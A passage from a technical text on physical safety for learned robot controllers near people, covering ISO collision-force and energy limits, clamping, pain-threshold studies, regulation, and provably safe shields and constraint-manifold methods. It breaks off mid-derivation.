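$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu K}}.$$

For a pressure limit $p_{\max}$ on a contact area $A$, $p_{\max} A$ takes the place of $F_{\max}$.

Svarny and colleagues calculate the permissible speed for a blow to the chest. The moving parts of their arm weigh 23.9 kg and it carries no load. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, so $m_R = 11.95$ kg. Its tables give $m_H = 40$ kg, $K = 25{,}000$ N/m and a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 9.2 kg. If the robot touches the chest with at least 1 cm², the permissible force is 240 N, and

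$$v_{\max} = \frac{240}{\sqrt{9.2 \times 25{,}000}} = 0.50 \text{ m/s}.$$

The arm ran at 0.42 m/s for safety. A contact area of 0.5 cm² would halve the permissible speed, so the gripper's shape matters as much as its speed. A larger contact area raises the permissible speed only up to a point, because force has its own limit. In this model, the chest's energy limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to a force of about 283 N, or a speed of 0.59 m/s.

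The speed in the formula is the relative speed between the person and the robot, so someone who walks into the arm at 1.6 m/s is already over the limit, even if the arm is standing still. Thumm and colleagues, like most others who work on such methods, assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, and count only the robot's speed. Power and force limiting therefore restricts only the robot's contribution to a collision.

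Thumm and colleagues cite measurements by Kirschner and colleagues as evidence that the rule of half the moving mass is wrong and that designers should use *reflected mass* instead. Reflected mass is how heavy an arm feels in a collision, which depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. In one test of Thumm and colleagues' own robot, it was 4.3 kg at the point of contact.

They also criticise a simpler option in the final draft of the 2025 standard ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a robot with an effective mass of more than about 16 kg exceeds the energy limit for a trapped hand, even with a blunt surface.

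A controller can combine both modes. The robot is within the rules if it is far enough away *or* slow enough, so a single constraint is

$$\min\big(S_p - d,\; v - v_{\max}\big) \le 0.$$

The two terms have different units, but only their signs matter. In one of Svarny and colleagues' set-ups, the arm runs at full speed until a tracked point on the body comes within about 1.3 m, then slows to 0.42 m/s. It stops only if the head comes within 0.6 m, because they read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any contact with the head while the robot moves. This was the fastest of their collaborative set-ups in a mock pick-and-place task. Safety shields for learned policies apply the same modes, and some are very cautious. In *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a simulated robot slows to 5 mm/s before it touches anyone.

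### Free impact and clamping

When a robot hits a hand in mid-air, the hand moves away. When it presses the hand against a table, the hand can't. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, work out the difference. If $U$ is the energy that the tissue can safely store, the robot may carry

$$E_{\text{free}} = \frac{m_R + m_H}{m_H}\,U \qquad \text{or} \qquad E_{\text{clamped}} = U.$$

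Clamping is equivalent to the same collision with an infinitely heavy body part. In a free impact, some of the robot's energy moves the limb, so less is left to compress it.

Being trapped lowers the permissible speed more for lighter body parts. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and an energy limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact. With the 11.95 kg robot above, the permissible speed is 1.31 m/s if the hand is free and 0.29 m/s if it is trapped. For the chest, it is 0.59 m/s free and 0.52 m/s trapped. If a blow to a free hand has to move the whole arm, which weighs 5.6 kg in this model, the permissible speed drops to 0.51 m/s.

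Zanella and colleagues object that ISO/TS 15066 handles clamping by scaling the force limits without changing the energy calculation. They consider the formula for a free impact physically inconsistent when the body part cannot move away. This matters in practice, since *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* names clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots. Because clamping continues after the initial contact, the robot has to keep the peak force within one limit during the first half second and the sustained force below a lower limit after that.

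Sharp shapes widen the gap further. Thumm and colleagues compiled energy limits, in joules, from the final draft of ISO 10218-2 for blunt contact and from skin-damage studies for sharper shapes:

| Body part | Blunt, free or clamped | Edge, clamped | Edge, free | Wedge, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 2.0 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 2.0 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
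| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A robot with an edge on its gripper may carry about 19 times as much energy towards a free hand as towards a trapped one. If the controller cannot predict whether a contact will trap the hand, it has to apply the lower limit. For the 11.95 kg robot with such an edge, that limit would be a speed of 6 centimetres per second.

### Who was hit, and how

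The limits in ISO/TS 15066 rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) traces the pressure limits to a study in which researchers squeezed 100 volunteers at 29 body locations with a small metal block. It traces the limits for impacts and for blunt contact to unverified estimates from the literature, which ISO regarded as preliminary.

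Behrens and colleagues set out to replace these estimates with measurements. They tested 28 body locations across 112 volunteers, who took part in different combinations of tests.

In the pinching tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed either a metal block (14 mm square with rounded edges) or a 30 mm foam disc into the skin at 1 mm per second. The volunteer held a switch and pressed it fully when the pressure began to hurt slightly, which made the block spring back. In the impact tests, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot about every five seconds, each time 0.05 m/s faster (0.01 m/s for the head), until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles just before a blow.

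Men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions, so Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that gives a limit for any chosen percentage of a mixed workforce.

Cushions and straps held each body part in a rigid frame, so even the pendulum tests did not let a limb swing away freely. The tests measure what the tissue tolerates, while the higher speeds for free impacts come from the two-mass model.

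The pain measurements leave out some muscles and some groups of people. The physicians involved ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control essential functions. The researchers also left out the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries. The model is for workers, and neither the limits nor the standards around them are meant for children, who would be among the people around a household robot. A designer could scale the masses down for a child but would have no comparable pain measurements.

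Researchers can measure where pain begins in volunteers, but they can't keep increasing the force until something breaks. To study injuries, they use dead tissue, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. According to Zanella and colleagues, such data provide little information about mild injuries, and Behrens and colleagues note that experiments on cadavers and animals often use loads that would typically be fatal.

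Tests on pig skin partly fill the gap. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes how researchers struck pig tissue, examined the damage, and derived the combinations of robot mass, speed and shape that cause injury. Robot controllers can look up a permissible speed directly from such data. However, these results are only assumed to apply to living people. The sharp-contact limits in the table above, for example, assume that human skin behaves like the skin on an animal's dew claw.

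### Pain as the criterion

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limit at the onset of pain and permits no injury, however slight. Pain is a difficult basis for a limit because it varies between people and is hard to measure objectively. Tissue damage is easier to define, and Zanella and colleagues write that injury thresholds vary less from person to person. But they argue that pain starts below the level of mild injury, so a robot that stays under the pain threshold should also avoid injuries. This makes the pain threshold a conservative choice while data on mild injuries are scarce.

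But the limits don't keep most people free of pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, another volunteer study, follows the specification and related research in using the third quartile of the measured thresholds, the value that three quarters of the measurements fall below. At a limit set there, most volunteers have already felt pain. In that study, even the third quartile for pain onset was lower than the ISO/TS 15066 limits, while the maximum bearable pain was higher. Only very few of the volunteers who went to their maximum had minor bruises. So for blunt contact, the limits permit some pain but probably leave a margin before serious injury.

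This reasoning doesn't hold for sharp edges. Thumm and colleagues cite tissue tests in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage when an edge clamped the tissue. The metal block used to test the volunteers had rounded edges, so their pain thresholds don't establish safe limits for contact with a screwdriver or a sheet of metal.

In the table of energy limits, the blunt-contact limits are based on pain and the wedge limits on skin damage, so the two are not on the same scale. The limit for a free hand is 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 from a blunt surface, although a wedge is surely no gentler. A designer who uses both sets of limits should at least cap the sharp-contact values at the blunt ones.

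A single energy value also cannot predict pain, because the same energy hurts more when concentrated on a small spot, and duration matters once contact lasts. Zanella and colleagues conclude that energy is useful for limiting a robot's motion before an impact, but that the limits themselves still have to come from force and pressure. In their view, a limit on impact energy cannot be used to assess prolonged contact, such as a robot supporting someone as they stand up.

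### The rules in October 2026

The current edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, dates from February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper and the surroundings. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes in part 1, including cybersecurity requirements, two classes of robot, and a method for measuring the maximum force of robots in the first class. Part 1 also now includes requirements for collaborative robots that were previously in ISO/TS 15066.

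ISO (2025) still describes the older document, ISO/TS 15066, as a complement to part 2. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, it will probably become a standard in its own right eventually.

Many of the robots in learning research fall outside this standard. Part 2 does not apply to consumer products, service robots open to the public, or healthcare. It also does not cover hazards that arise when a mobile platform moves an arm around. The standard would not cover the cup robot from the first section in a home, or the hazards of that robot's driving in a factory. The designers of such a robot can borrow the limits, but they can't claim that compliance with ISO 10218 shows it is safe.

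Neither ANSI's list of changes nor ISO's summary of part 2 mentions learned behaviour. In practice, a factory could therefore use a learned policy, provided that a separate safety function can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy commands. The two documents give a manufacturer little help if the safety function itself is learned.

European law is more specific. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", and it requires machines with such behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. "Self-evolving" clearly describes a robot that keeps learning at work, but it less clearly describes one whose policy the manufacturer froze before delivery.

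Robots that balance need separate rules, because most of the methods above end by stopping the robot. An arm bolted to a bench is usually safe when it stops and loses power, but a humanoid robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid. In 2025, ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. The project covers stability and does not set out to regulate learned control.

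### How reliable the safety function has to be

All these limits are useless if the system that enforces them fails. A sensor may overlook a person, or a stop command may not reach the motors. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the *dangerous failure rate*, the average probability per operating hour that the safety function fails in a way that could hurt someone. The level that a robot needs follows from a risk assessment. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, write that collaborative applications commonly aim for level d:

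$$10^{-7} \le \text{dangerous failures per hour} < 10^{-6}.$$

For 1,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year, this means between 0.2 and 2 dangerous failures a year across the fleet. A failure can injure someone only if a person is within reach when it happens.

The level is hard for a learned component to meet. A camera system that analyses 30 images a second processes 108,000 an hour. If every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, the system would have to miss a person in fewer than one in 100 billion images. This calculation overstates the difficulty because the next image often corrects a single miss, but it shows that a test accuracy of 99.9% is weak evidence that a person in front of the camera is safe.

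A system's performance level under ISO 13849-1 depends on both its failure rate and how it is built, for example whether it detects its own faults. Thumm, Frei and colleagues estimate that the failure rate of a camera-based system falls just inside the range for level d, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient.

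## Proofs based on worst-case human movement

A robot arm with a learned policy can use a *safety shield* as its separate safety function. The shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it cannot verify as safe. Thumm and Althoff built a shield and proved that the arm comes to a complete stop before anyone can touch it, whatever the policy proposes. The proof covers every human movement below a set speed, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the person will do.

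### How the shield checks a movement

Every 200 ms, the policy proposes a target angle for each joint, and a planner computes an *intended trajectory* to these targets. The shield works in steps of 4 ms, so it runs 50 times for each action of the policy. In every step:

1. The shield takes the next 4 ms of the intended trajectory and appends a *failsafe trajectory*, a braking motion that ends in a full stop.
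2. It computes the *reachable occupancy* of each robot link, which is all the space that the link could occupy until the robot stands still.
3. It computes the reachable occupancy of each part of the person's body over the same period.
4. If no robot occupancy intersects a human one, the robot executes the 4 ms of the intended trajectory. Otherwise, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

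While the robot executes one 4 ms step, the shield checks the next. A check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop.

SaRA, an open-source tool for this kind of analysis, computes the human occupancy by growing a capsule around each limb. In its simplest motion model, every joint can move in any direction at up to $v_{\max}$. If the sensors measure joint positions to within $\varepsilon$ and with a delay $\delta$, then after a time $t$ the limb must lie inside a capsule of radius

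$$R(t) = r + \varepsilon + v_{\max}\,(\delta + t),$$

where $r$ is the limb's own radius. Take a forearm of radius 5 cm, a measurement error of 1 cm, a delay of 10 ms and a top speed of 2 m/s. After 0.225 seconds the capsule has a radius of 53 cm, so the shield treats the forearm as an object more than a metre thick.

The robot's capsules stay much tighter because its motion is known. SaRA joins a link's positions at the start and end of a short interval $\Delta t$ with straight lines, then adds a margin because the actual path may curve. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) give this margin as $a\,\Delta t^2/8$ for a point with acceleration up to $a$. At 10 m/s² and 4 ms, the margin is 0.02 mm. They also compare the robot's and person's occupancies interval by interval, so the robot can pass through a spot that the person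 could reach only after the robot has left.

The failsafe trajectory follows the same path as the intended one and changes only the speed. This makes it quick to compute and keeps the robot on the way to its target, but it also means the shield can only brake and never moves the arm out of someone's way.

An intervention can last as little as 4 ms, because the shield keeps checking new intended trajectories while the robot brakes, and the robot speeds up again if one passes.

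Checking only once per action would be simpler, but Thumm and colleagues point out in *Human-Robot Gym* that it would be very restrictive. The shield would have to allow for everything the person could do during the 200 ms action as well as during braking. If braking takes 225 ms, a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel 85 cm during the action and braking combined, compared with 45 cm during braking alone.

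### Why the guarantee has no time limit

The failsafe trajectory ensures that the robot always has a safe action. The proof uses induction over time steps to show that the robot has a verified failsafe trajectory at the start of every step.

The robot starts at rest, and its first failsafe trajectory is to stay where it is. Now suppose the robot has a verified failsafe trajectory at the start of some step. If the new check succeeds, the robot executes 4 ms of the intended trajectory, and the braking motion appended to it becomes the new failsafe trajectory. If the check fails, the robot executes the first 4 ms of the old failsafe trajectory and keeps the rest, which is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the robot stops. Either way, the robot has a verified failsafe trajectory at the start of the next step, and so at the start of every later one.

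This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee is the same for random actions at the start of training, a half-trained network, and a network that changes after every update. This is safe exploration in the strict sense, because the constraint holds at every step. The guarantee can also hold on a slow computer, as long as the system treats a check that doesn't finish in time as failed.

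### How far away the robot has to brake

The robot has to brake when the person could otherwise reach it before it stops, so the distance depends on the braking time. Thumm and Althoff limit braking to an acceleration of $a = 10$ rad/s² and a jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes) of $j = 400$ rad/s³ for each joint. The braking acceleration needs $a/j = 0.025$ seconds to build up and as long to fade out. A joint that turns at speed $\omega$ therefore stops after

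$$T = \frac{\omega}{a} + \frac{a}{j},$$

provided that $\omega$ is at least 0.25 rad/s. At the maximum speed of 2 rad/s, this gives $0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225$ seconds.

In that time, a hand at 2 m/s covers 45 cm. The robot also keeps moving, at half its initial speed on average. If the joint swings a straight arm of length $\ell = 0.8$ m directly towards the hand, the gap at which the robot has to start braking is

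$$\Big(v_{\max} + \frac{\ell\,\omega}{2}\Big)\,T.$$

| Joint speed | Time to stop | Hand's movement | Arm's movement | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 0.225 s | 45 cm | 18 cm | 63 cm |
| 1 rad/s | 0.125 s | 25 cm | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.075 s | 15 cm | 1.5 cm | 16.5 cm |

Measurement error and delay add to the required distance, as do two 4 ms steps, one in which the shield computes and one in which the robot executes the step just checked. At full speed, these two steps add about 3 cm.

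The gap shrinks quickly as the robot slows down, so the shield can let an arm work close to a person. According to Thumm and colleagues, such methods let a robot keep operating about 20 cm from a person. Svarny and colleagues' arm needed a protective distance of more than a metre, mainly because it took 0.53 seconds to react and stop.

Hard braking is essential. The intended trajectories use much gentler limits, 2 rad/s² for acceleration and 15 rad/s³ for jerk, to spare the joints. With those limits, a stop from 2 rad/s would take 1.13 seconds and the hand would travel 2.3 m. The gentle limits also make the full-speed example unlikely in the published experiments, because each target is at most 0.4 radians away and the planner has to be able to stop there. This keeps the joints below about 1.3 rad/s.

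### What the proof assumes

The proof that the robot stops before contact rests on these assumptions:

- No part of the person's body moves faster than a fixed speed. Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s.
- The sensors measure the position of every human joint to within a known error and, in later versions, a known delay.
- The robot follows its planned trajectory exactly or, in later versions, to within a known error.
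- The robot starts from a standstill.
- A robot that has stopped is safe.

The speed limit is the easiest of these to violate. Suppose the arm in the example starts to brake with a gap of 63 cm, and the hand comes in at 3 m/s instead of 2. They meet after about 0.15 seconds, while the end of the arm is still moving at just under 0.5 m/s. The robot has lost most of its speed by then, but the guarantee has failed. Thumm, Frei and colleagues removed all recordings with movements faster than 2 m/s before they evaluated their camera-based version of the shield, so that evaluation can't show how often people exceed the limit.

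The SARA shield, a later version that permits contact, assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s. This is the standard walking speed, and it is hard to justify for someone working with their hands beside the robot.

The measurement assumption is demanding too, because it requires a bound on the measurement error for every human joint, even a wrist hidden behind a box. Thumm and colleagues used motion capture to meet it in their laboratory tests. The tracking assumption is easier to check because engineers can measure a robot's tracking errors before they use it, but the measured bound holds only for the loads and conditions they tested.

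#### Contact with a stopped robot

The proof establishes only passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest whenever contact occurs. It does not rule out a person walking into the robot after it has stopped.

The proof requires every failsafe trajectory to end in a state that stays acceptable whatever the person does next. That state can't depend on distance, because someone who keeps walking towards the robot can reach it in any position. Standing still is the obvious choice for an arm on a bench, but it would be a poor one for a robot holding a hot pan.

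Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found a case where stopping doesn't prevent a violation. In one task of a simulated benchmark, a robot has to press the correct button among several, and the correct button can change while the robot is touching it. A robot that has stopped against the button then violates the constraint without moving. They left the buttons out of the shield, so these violations remained, but the shielded robots had no collisions with the other obstacles.

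### Permitting contact

For its two handover tasks, *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for robot learning, lets the arm touch people at 5 mm/s. The arm moves at full speed unless contact is possible. If the arm acts like a mass of 4.3 kg at the point of contact, its kinetic energy at 5 mm/s is about 0.00005 joules, roughly 9,000 times less than the limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact with a hand. At that speed, the gripper takes 20 seconds to move the last 10 cm.

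The SARA shield replaces this fixed speed with a limit on kinetic energy for each body part. Thumm and colleagues describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which IEEE Transactions on Robotics accepted for publication in 2026. As before, the shield checks one step of the intended trajectory plus a full stop. But for every link, body part and interval, the check now succeeds if any of these conditions holds:

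- The two occupancies do not intersect.
- They intersect, the robot cannot trap the body part, and the link's energy is below the limit for a free impact.
- They intersect, the robot could trap the body part, and the link's energy is below the limit for clamping.

The robot now only has to slow to a permissible contact speed before a person could reach it, rather than stop. If the end of the arm has an effective mass of 4.3 kg and a blunt surface, it may touch a hand at 0.48 m/s. In the braking example, the arm slows from 1.6 m/s to that speed in 0.15 seconds, while a full stop takes 0.225 seconds. If the gripper has an edge, the permissible speed is 0.42 m/s for a free hand but only 0.10 m/s for a trapped one.

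The shield does not use the reflected mass to calculate energy, because nobody knows the direction of the blow in advance. For contact with link $i$, it uses

$$T_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q_{(i)}^\top B(q)\,\dot q_{(i)},$$

where $B(q)$ is the robot's inertia matrix and $\dot q_{(i)}$ contains the joint speeds, with every joint beyond link $i$ set to zero because those joints don't move the link. This counts energy in every direction, so the real robot has to move somewhat more slowly than in the example. The shield evaluates the energy only at the start and end of each interval. Strictly, the proof would also have to rule out a peak in between, although the difference over a few milliseconds should be tiny.

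#### Ruling out clamping

A robot can clamp a body part against a fixed surface, such as a table, or between two of its own links. The simplest way to rule out clamping against a table is to show that the person's reachable occupancy doesn't touch the table. This test almost always fails when someone is working at the table, so the shield uses further tests.

Clamping is impossible if the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part. The shield uses the 95th percentile from a German standard on body measurements as the body part's thickness. This relies on someone informing the system about larger people. The shield can also rule out clamping between pairs of links that the robot's design keeps apart.

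Clamping is also impossible if the whole link is moving away from the table. It isn't enough to check the closest point, because a link can lift at one end while the other end comes down. Let $n$ be the direction away from the table, $\dot p_1$ the velocity of one end of the link's central line, $L$ the length of that line, $r$ the link's radius and $\omega$ its angular velocity. Every point on the link moves away from the table if

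$$n^\top \dot p_1 - (r + L)\,\lVert n \times \omega \rVert > 0.$$

For example, one end of a link with $L = 40$ cm and $r = 5$ cm rises at 0.3 m/s while the link tilts at 0.5 rad/s. Every point on the link rises at $0.3 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.075$ m/s or faster, so the link can't trap anything against the table. At 0.8 rad/s, the lower bound is −0.06 m/s. Part of the link could then be moving down, so the shield has to apply the clamping limit. The full method adds terms for measurement errors and for changes in velocity within an interval.

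If a hand is 4 cm thick, a 6 cm gap is too wide to trap one hand but can trap two hands on top of each other. The shield therefore combines body parts that could touch, including those of different people, into a single virtual part. It adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

#### Additional assumptions

Contact makes the guarantee depend on more information. The shield needs the masses of the robot's parts, the shape of the gripper and a model of every surface that could trap someone. The energy limits also have to be right.

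The proof is less pessimistic than it first appears, because the shield also relies on people not actively moving into a harmful contact. Its check for whether contact is possible allows for a person moving at 1.6 m/s in any direction, but its calculation of how hard the contact would be includes only the robot's motion. If the robot moves at 0.48 m/s and a hand comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, the energy of their relative motion is about 19 times what the shield allowed for.

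### Tests of the contact version

Thumm and colleagues first tested how much the shield slows a robot down. Six people performed five tasks beside a stationary arm, such as building a tower of blocks or driving in screws, for three minutes each. The researchers then replayed these 30 recordings in simulation while the arm moved between two positions on the table. They measured how much of its movement the arm completed, compared with an arm without any safety measures. These are the averages for a blunt gripper:

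| Method | Movement completed | Proof under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield without the clamping tests | 82.3% | Yes |
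| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The original shield uses the method in the third row. The two methods with a limit of 0.25 m/s have no proof because even a light robot with a sharp tool can cause injuries at that speed. The method based on reflected mass assumes that the person stands still.

The results for sharp grippers were almost the same, 92.5% for the SARA shield, because most possible contacts in these tasks were free impacts. The clamping tests should make no difference for blunt grippers, because the energy limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the robot traps the body part. The reported gain of ten percentage points for blunt grippers probably has some other cause.

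The researchers then ran both kinds of shield on a real arm while someone did the same tasks next to it. The arm completed 93.7% of the movement with the SARA shield, compared with 55.9% with the shield that always stops. These results agree well with the simulation. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place routine in all these tests. The proof also holds for a learned policy, but the shield may be less efficient with one, for example if the policy keeps steering towards people.

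Two further experiments measured collisions. In the clamping tests, the arm pressed against a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. ISO sets no force limits for sharp shapes, so the researchers derived them from the energy limits with $F = \sqrt{2KT}$. For an edge against the chest, a stiffness $K$ of 25,000 N/m and an energy limit $T$ of 0.02 joules give a force limit of 32 N. They took five measurements for each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. However, they entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the experiment tested whether the robot slows down enough once the shield detects possible clamping, but did not test the sensors.

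For free impacts, the arm struck a pendulum that stood in for a limb, with masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg and energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. The researchers calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing, and it stayed below the limit for every mass. This doesn't show that the robot's energy was also below the limit, because the pendulum can gain less energy than the robot had, so its swing gives only a lower bound. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, a 1.1 kg pendulum would take up only about two thirds of the energy of a 4.3 kg mass. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that the collisions may not have been elastic.

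### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case proofs is that people rarely do the worst thing possible. Someone tightening a screw will almost certainly not lunge at the robot, but the shield has to allow for it at every step. Thumm, Frei and colleagues, whose team includes both developers of the original shield, call the existing certifiable methods highly conservative for this reason. In the tests above, the robot lost about 40% of its movement under the original method. Sudden braking can also be unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the robot, and recovering from a full stop takes time.

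Even the original method, though, is much less cautious than ordinary industrial practice, in which the robot stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 m of its base and kept only 6.8% of its movement. The objection about excessive caution is also much weaker when the task permits contact, because the SARA shield lost only about 7%. It remains strong for tools that must never touch anyone while they move.

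Thumm, Pelat and Althoff address the sudden braking. A reward penalty for each intervention was hard to tune. In one simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided interventions above all else and its performance collapsed.

Their alternative is to test each action in full before the robot starts it. If the complete action followed by a stop could lead to a collision, the software changes the action in one of two ways:

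- *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes the test. If none does, the robot uses a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
- *Proactive projection* moves the target back along a straight line towards the robot's current position until the way is clear. If the robot is already inside the space that the person could reach, it heads for the nearest point outside.

The original shield keeps running underneath, so a poor replacement can't make the robot unsafe.

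They tested both methods on a simulated arm that reaches for targets near a person. With the shield alone, the robot needed a failsafe intervention in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both methods reduced the rate to about 0.25%, which is about one intervention instead of ten in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. A learning method that tries to keep interventions under a fixed limit failed to learn a good policy for this task, even after extensive tuning. On the real arm, both methods moved the robot away from the space the person could reach, which made its motion smoother.

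Replacement was less effective in the simpler navigation tasks from the benchmark with the buttons, because random draws often failed to find a safe action. Projection worked in all of these tasks.

The two methods intervene less often, but they do not let the robot go closer to people. Testing the whole action in advance is stricter than testing 4 ms of it, so the robot changes course earlier and more smoothly, and it keeps a greater distance.

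Thumm and Althoff's shield is cautious partly because it is designed around only some of the ways the robot could reach safety. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) treats shielding as a game between a controller and its surroundings. A shield is *maximally permissive* if it blocks an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Thumm and Althoff's shield isn't maximally permissive, because it also blocks actions after which the robot could swerve to safety but couldn't brake in time.

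Computing a maximally permissive shield for an arm would be very difficult because Cano and colleagues' method needs a finite list of states. With only ten values for each of six joint angles and six joint speeds, the list would have a trillion entries, even without the person's states. Such a shield would also have to allow for a sudden lunge by the person. Making it less cautious about lunges requires a narrower model of human movement, such as a learned prediction, and the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

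## Guarantees from restricting the robot's possible actions

A controller can also assume that the person will keep moving at their current velocity until the next control step, and renew this assumption 30 times a second. This assumption is much narrower than the shield's and lets the robot steer out of the person's way as well as brake. The cup robot uses such a method, ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold). ATACOM translates every output of the policy, even a random one, into a movement that respects the constraints, whereas a shield checks actions that the policy has already chosen.

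### From an inequality to an equality

Liu, Tateo and colleagues introduced ATACOM in 2021, in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. Their version handles constraints that depend only on the robot's own joints, $c(q) \le 0$. For each constraint they add a *slack variable* $\mu$, an extra number that takes up the unused room:

$$c(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0.$$

If the robot is 10 cm farther away than its margin requires, then $c = -0.1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0.1$. A square can't be negative, so any pair $(q, \mu)$ that satisfies the equation also satisfies $c \le 0$. These pairs form the *constraint manifold*, a surface in a space enlarged by the slack variables.

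The robot stays on this surface as long as the left-hand side doesn't change, which means that

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial q}\,\dot q + \mu\,\dot\mu = 0.$$

The velocities $(\dot q, \dot\mu)$ that satisfy this equation are the directions tangent to the surface. ATACOM computes a set of basis directions, collects them as the columns of a matrix $N$, and lets the policy choose only how much of each to use:

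$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot q\\ \dot\mu\end{bmatrix} = N\alpha.$$

The equation holds for any numbers $\alpha$ the policy picks. The learning algorithm therefore solves an ordinary unconstrained problem, and it needs neither a safe policy to start from nor a backup policy.

Constraints with slack variables don't reduce how many numbers the policy chooses. For example, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-joint arm to play air hockey under 21 constraints. There are 28 velocities, one for each joint and each slack variable, and the 21 equations leave seven of them free. A constraint that must hold exactly, such as keeping the mallet on the table's surface, has no slack variable and removes one of the seven.

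A real controller moves the robot in short straight steps, so each step along a tangent to a curved surface takes the robot slightly off that surface. ATACOM adds a correction term that pulls the robot back in proportion to the error.

### Adding a moving person

For the cup robot, Liu and colleagues extended the method to constraints $c(q, x)$ that also depend on the person's pose $x$. They describe the robot by $\dot q = f(q) + G(q)\,a$, where $a$ is the command, $f$ is how the robot would move without a command, and $G$ is the effect of the command. This form also covers a wheeled base, which can drive forwards and turn but can't slide sideways. The condition for staying on the manifold becomes

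$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial c}{\partial q} f + \frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\,\dot x}_{F} \;+\; \frac{\partial c}{\partial q}\,G\,a \;+\; s\,\dot\mu = 0,$$

where $s$ is the slope of the slack term (it was $\mu$ in the version above). The person's velocity $\dot x$ now enters the equation through $F$, the *drift*, which is the rate at which the constraint value changes without any command. With $J = \big[\tfrac{\partial c}{\partial q} G \;\; s\big]$, the solution is

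$$\begin{bmatrix}a\\ \dot\mu\end{bmatrix} = N\alpha - J^{\dagger}F.$$

The pseudoinverse $J^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest combined change in $a$ and $\dot\mu$ that cancels the drift. The policy controls only the first term, and the controller itself corrects for the person's movement.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose a robot and a person move only along one line. The robot's velocity $a$ is positive when it moves towards the person, and the person's velocity $v$ is negative when the person moves towards the robot. The gap beyond the required margin is $g = d - \delta$, so $c = -g$, and $c$ changes at the rate $a - v$.

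The cup robot's developers replaced the quadratic slack because $\mu$ and $-\mu$ give the same gap. The policy doesn't observe the slack variable, so the same output could move the robot in opposite directions in what looked like the same situation. One replacement is the exponential slack,

$$c + e^{\beta\mu} = 0,$$

which gives each gap exactly one value of $\mu$. Its slope is $s = \beta e^{\beta\mu} = \beta g$, so the robot has to satisfy

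$$a - v + s\,\dot\mu = 0.$$

Without the person's movement, the solutions are multiples of $(s, -1)$. Projecting the policy's intended direction $(1, 0)$ onto that line gives $(s^2, -s)/(1+s^2)$. The smallest correction for the person's movement is $(1, s)\,v/(1+s^2)$. Adding the first components gives the robot's velocity:

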